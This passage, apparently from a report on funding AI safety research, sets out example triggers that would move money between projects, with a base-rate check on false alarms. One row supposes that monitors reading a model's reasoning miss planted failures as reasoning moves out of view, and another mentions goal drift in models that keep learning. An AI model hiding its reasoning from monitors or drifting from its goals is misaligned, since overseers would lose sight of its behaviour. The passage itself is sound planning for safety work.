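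For safety research, some of the triggers should concern the design of human-level AI as well as its arrival date. The thresholds below are examples, and a funder would need to choose its own before the evidence arrives.

| What researchers observe | What it suggests | What the funder should consider |
|---|---|---|
| AI does over half of the research at two leading companies, by an independent measure | A shorter timeline | Move money from slow projects to safeguards that companies can use within a year |
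| Epoch's index rises by less than five points in a year, compared with about 16 recently | A longer timeline | Put more into training and theory |
| Monitors that read a model's reasoning miss twice as many planted failures as they did on the previous model | Reasoning is moving out of view | Move money from reading written reasoning to testing behaviour and internal activity |
| A company sells a model that keeps changing its parameters as it works | Continual learning has arrived | Repeat safety tests during use and start the postponed work on goal drift |
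| A planner with a learned world model matches leading LLMs on ordinary office work at a similar cost | LLMs have a serious rival | Test which existing safeguards carry over before customers depend on the new system |
| A new design improves faster than transformers with added computing power, in tests by two independent groups | The leading design may change | Pay small teams to build monitors and tests for it |

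The last trigger could go off years before the new design overtakes the old one, when the warning would be most useful, but it would also produce more false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any year that a new design is about to replace LLMs. A trigger that goes off in 90% of the years when this is true, and in 10% of the years when it isn't, will be wrong half the time it goes off.

A funder can allow for this by starting with steps that are cheap to reverse. For example, it could pay two teams for six months to try existing safety tests on the new design and move more money only if those tests stop working. Someone also has to check the triggers often enough. In late 2025, four leading companies released major new models within 25 days, so an annual review could miss several generations of AI.
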